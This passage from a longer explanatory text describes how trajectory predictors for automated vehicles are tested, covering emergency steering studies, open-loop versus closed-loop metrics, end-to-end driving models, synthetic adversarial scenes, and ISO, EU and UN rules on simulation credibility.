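Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, put a pedestrian predictor into a real test vehicle. The group included researchers from the Dutch research organisation TNO and the car supplier Bosch. They picked four situations from German accident data that account for 75.4% of 1,541 pedestrians killed or severely injured.

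The vehicle detects pedestrians with radar and cameras. Its predictor outputs a path, with a probability distribution of the pedestrian's position and heading at each moment. The software checks whether this path and the vehicle's planned path lead to a collision. If they do, it generates braking and steering manoeuvres, estimates the risk of each and carries out the least risky one. The researchers kept all steering within the lane and limited the turning rate so that a human driver could take over if the system malfunctioned.

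They found that the vehicle made safer decisions when it accounted for the forecast's uncertainty, and that emergency steering could help avoid collisions that braking alone would not prevent. In this design, the errors that matter most are those that hide a possible collision. If the predictor wrongly expects a pedestrian to stay on the pavement, the software finds no collision and never considers an emergency manoeuvre. An equally large error about somebody who is walking away does not affect the vehicle's decision. The most useful synthetic trajectories for testing this vehicle would therefore be those where the pedestrian's true path crosses the vehicle's and the predicted path does not.

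### Why test the predictor alone

In the cyclist example, the harmless error and the dangerous one both occur because the predictor doesn't recognise the turn. A closed-loop test with the car on the right misses this fault, which then goes unnoticed until a car on the left meets the same cyclist. A test of the predictor alone detects it in both cases. Weighting errors by their effect on one plan also hides faults that happen not to matter in the test scene.

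Testing with only one planner can also miss faults in a predictor. Bouzidi and colleagues found that AutoBot's forecasts changed much more from one moment to the next than those of the other full-size predictors. AutoBot scored 0.09 below perfect predictions with the several-path planner. The gap was 0.16 with the one-path planner, because that planner follows the most probable path and had to keep changing its plan. A supplier who tested AutoBot only with the several-path planner would underestimate the problem for a customer who uses the one-path planner. It is simpler to measure the stability of the forecasts directly, which requires no planner.

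Open-loop tests are also much faster to run than simulated drives. Bouzidi and colleagues scored their predictors on 154,112 recorded cases from nuPlan but ran only 50 scenes in simulation. Driving tests in the CARLA simulator take hours per model, and a model's driving score can vary by about 5 points out of 100 between runs. Developers therefore can't wait for enough simulated drives to check every new version of a predictor for rare failures.

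The two kinds of test can use the same synthetic rides. A tester can place a simulated car at many distances, speeds and lane positions around each ride, and count the cases in which acting on the forecast leads to a collision that acting on the true path would avoid. For the turning cyclist, some of the cars on the left would add to the count, but none of those on the right would. The count indicates how dangerous the error could be without depending on one arbitrary position. The calculation needs a simple braking rule, so the count still depends on the planner, but the tester can repeat the calculation with a second rule.

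### When one network both predicts and plans

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images, and often other sensor data, directly into a path for the vehicle. Some of these models also forecast the movements of other road users, but the planned path may ignore even a good forecast. Testers therefore usually score the planned path, and displacement error then measures its distance from the path a human driver took.

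This distance is a poor predictor of how well a model drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven end-to-end models. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 m, and a driving score of 37.7 in simulation. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 m and the best driving score, 65.9. The researchers report a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, but the figures in their table give about −0.14. A correlation of −1 would mean that a smaller error always goes with better driving. With seven models, neither value differs reliably from zero.

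A different open-loop score did much better. It comes from the NAVSIM benchmark, which checks what would happen if the vehicle followed its planned path for 4 seconds while everyone else moved as recorded:

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}.$$

$NC$ measures whether the plan avoids collisions that are the vehicle's fault, $DAC$ whether it stays on the drivable area, $TTC$ whether it keeps enough time to collision, $C$ comfort, and $EP$ progress along the route. A plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero, however close it is to the human driver's path. Across eight models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance in simulation.

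This is strong evidence that an open-loop test can predict a closed-loop score, but weaker evidence that it can predict safety. The driving score had a correlation of 0.83 with progress alone, but only 0.45 with avoiding collisions. The models' collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, so there was little difference to compare. Under one of the driving score's two sets of rules, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a route by 0.50, and each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.70. Two such penalties multiply it by 0.49, which lowers the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. A tester interested in safety should therefore report collisions separately.

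According to Wang, Jiang and colleagues, researchers at Waymo found that closed-loop failures fall in a regular way as open-loop error falls within one family of models, but that this pattern does not hold across families. A developer can therefore use open-loop error to follow progress on a single model, but a buyer can't use it to choose between two suppliers.

The choice of error measure also matters. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) examined a driving model that outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. Errors in the path resulting from these commands were more closely related to success in simulation than errors in the commands. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested vision-language models on increasingly difficult questions about traffic scenes and then let them drive. Scores on the most basic questions had a rank correlation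 of 0.66 with driving performance, compared with 0.42 for questions that required more reasoning. Both results support using open-loop tests as an early filter.

Synthetic trajectories are harder to use with these models. A list of a cyclist's positions is enough to test a separate predictor, but an end-to-end model needs camera images of the cyclist. *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a diffusion model that generates such video. A tester can change where the other road users go, what they look like or how the vehicle itself moves, and leave the rest as it was. When driving models were tested on the altered scenes, their collision rate over 3 seconds rose by an average of 173%.

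As with the Kassel VAE, the tester needs a control, here the collision rate on video from the same generator with the scene unchanged. Without it, the tester can't tell whether some of the collisions come from flaws in the generated images.

A collision is also harder to explain. If an end-to-end model hits the generated cyclist, it may have failed to detect them, predicted that they would ride straight on, or predicted the turn but planned badly. To narrow down the cause, the tester can change one thing at a time, first making the cyclist easier to see and then showing the turn earlier, and check which change prevents the collision.

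### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a predictor working as designed but failing to predict a left turn. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise its aim as the absence of unreasonable risk from insufficient performance, including the limitations of sensors and models. The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones, but the standard sets no percentage for coverage.

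ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024 and covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, one step below a full international standard. Developers who follow it make a safety argument that also covers the data they used for training and testing. It applies to learned predictors and to the synthetic data used to test them.

In August 2022, the European Union adopted Regulation 2022/1426 for the approval of automated driving systems. It lists traffic scenarios that manufacturers have to consider, and sets out how to judge whether their simulation tools are credible. Manufacturers have to show that simulation results are close enough to reality for their intended purpose.

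The United Nations adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules take effect in January 2027. They consist of a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement and a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement, with parallel requirements. The UN Regulation is number 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. NHTSA (2026), the American road safety regulator, asked for public comments on the draft of the Global Technical Regulation in January 2026. China's representative told the UN working group that the corresponding Chinese regulation builds on the same draft but adds more detailed provisions.

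According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and a safety case showing that the system can perform the entire driving task, but it doesn't mention prediction models. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a safety case as claims, arguments and supporting evidence.

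According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the UN forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer could therefore include a predictor's results on synthetic cyclists as evidence, but it would have to justify both using the synthetic cyclists and the conclusion it draws from the results.

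A simulator must represent both the vehicle and other road users credibly. It may reproduce the vehicle's braking distance to within a few centimetres yet contain no cyclists who turn left without warning. Track tests can check the braking, but to check the cyclists' behaviour, the manufacturer needs recordings of real cyclists that were not used to develop the simulator or the predictor, such as the smartphone recordings from Berlin.

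Many details are still undecided. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) reported in May that work on the accompanying guidance document was continuing. The same month, France held a workshop on extending virtual testing to other vehicle regulations. Most participants wanted to start from the new text on automated driving, but *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility among the points still to be agreed.

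The rules also require manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences after the vehicles are on the road, and these reports could help check synthetic tests. If a manufacturer's weighted tests predict 20 missed wrong-way cyclists per million and the fleet records 200, either people ride the wrong way more often than estimated or the predictor does worse on real riders than on generated ones. The manufacturer could find out which from the saved histories of those encounters.
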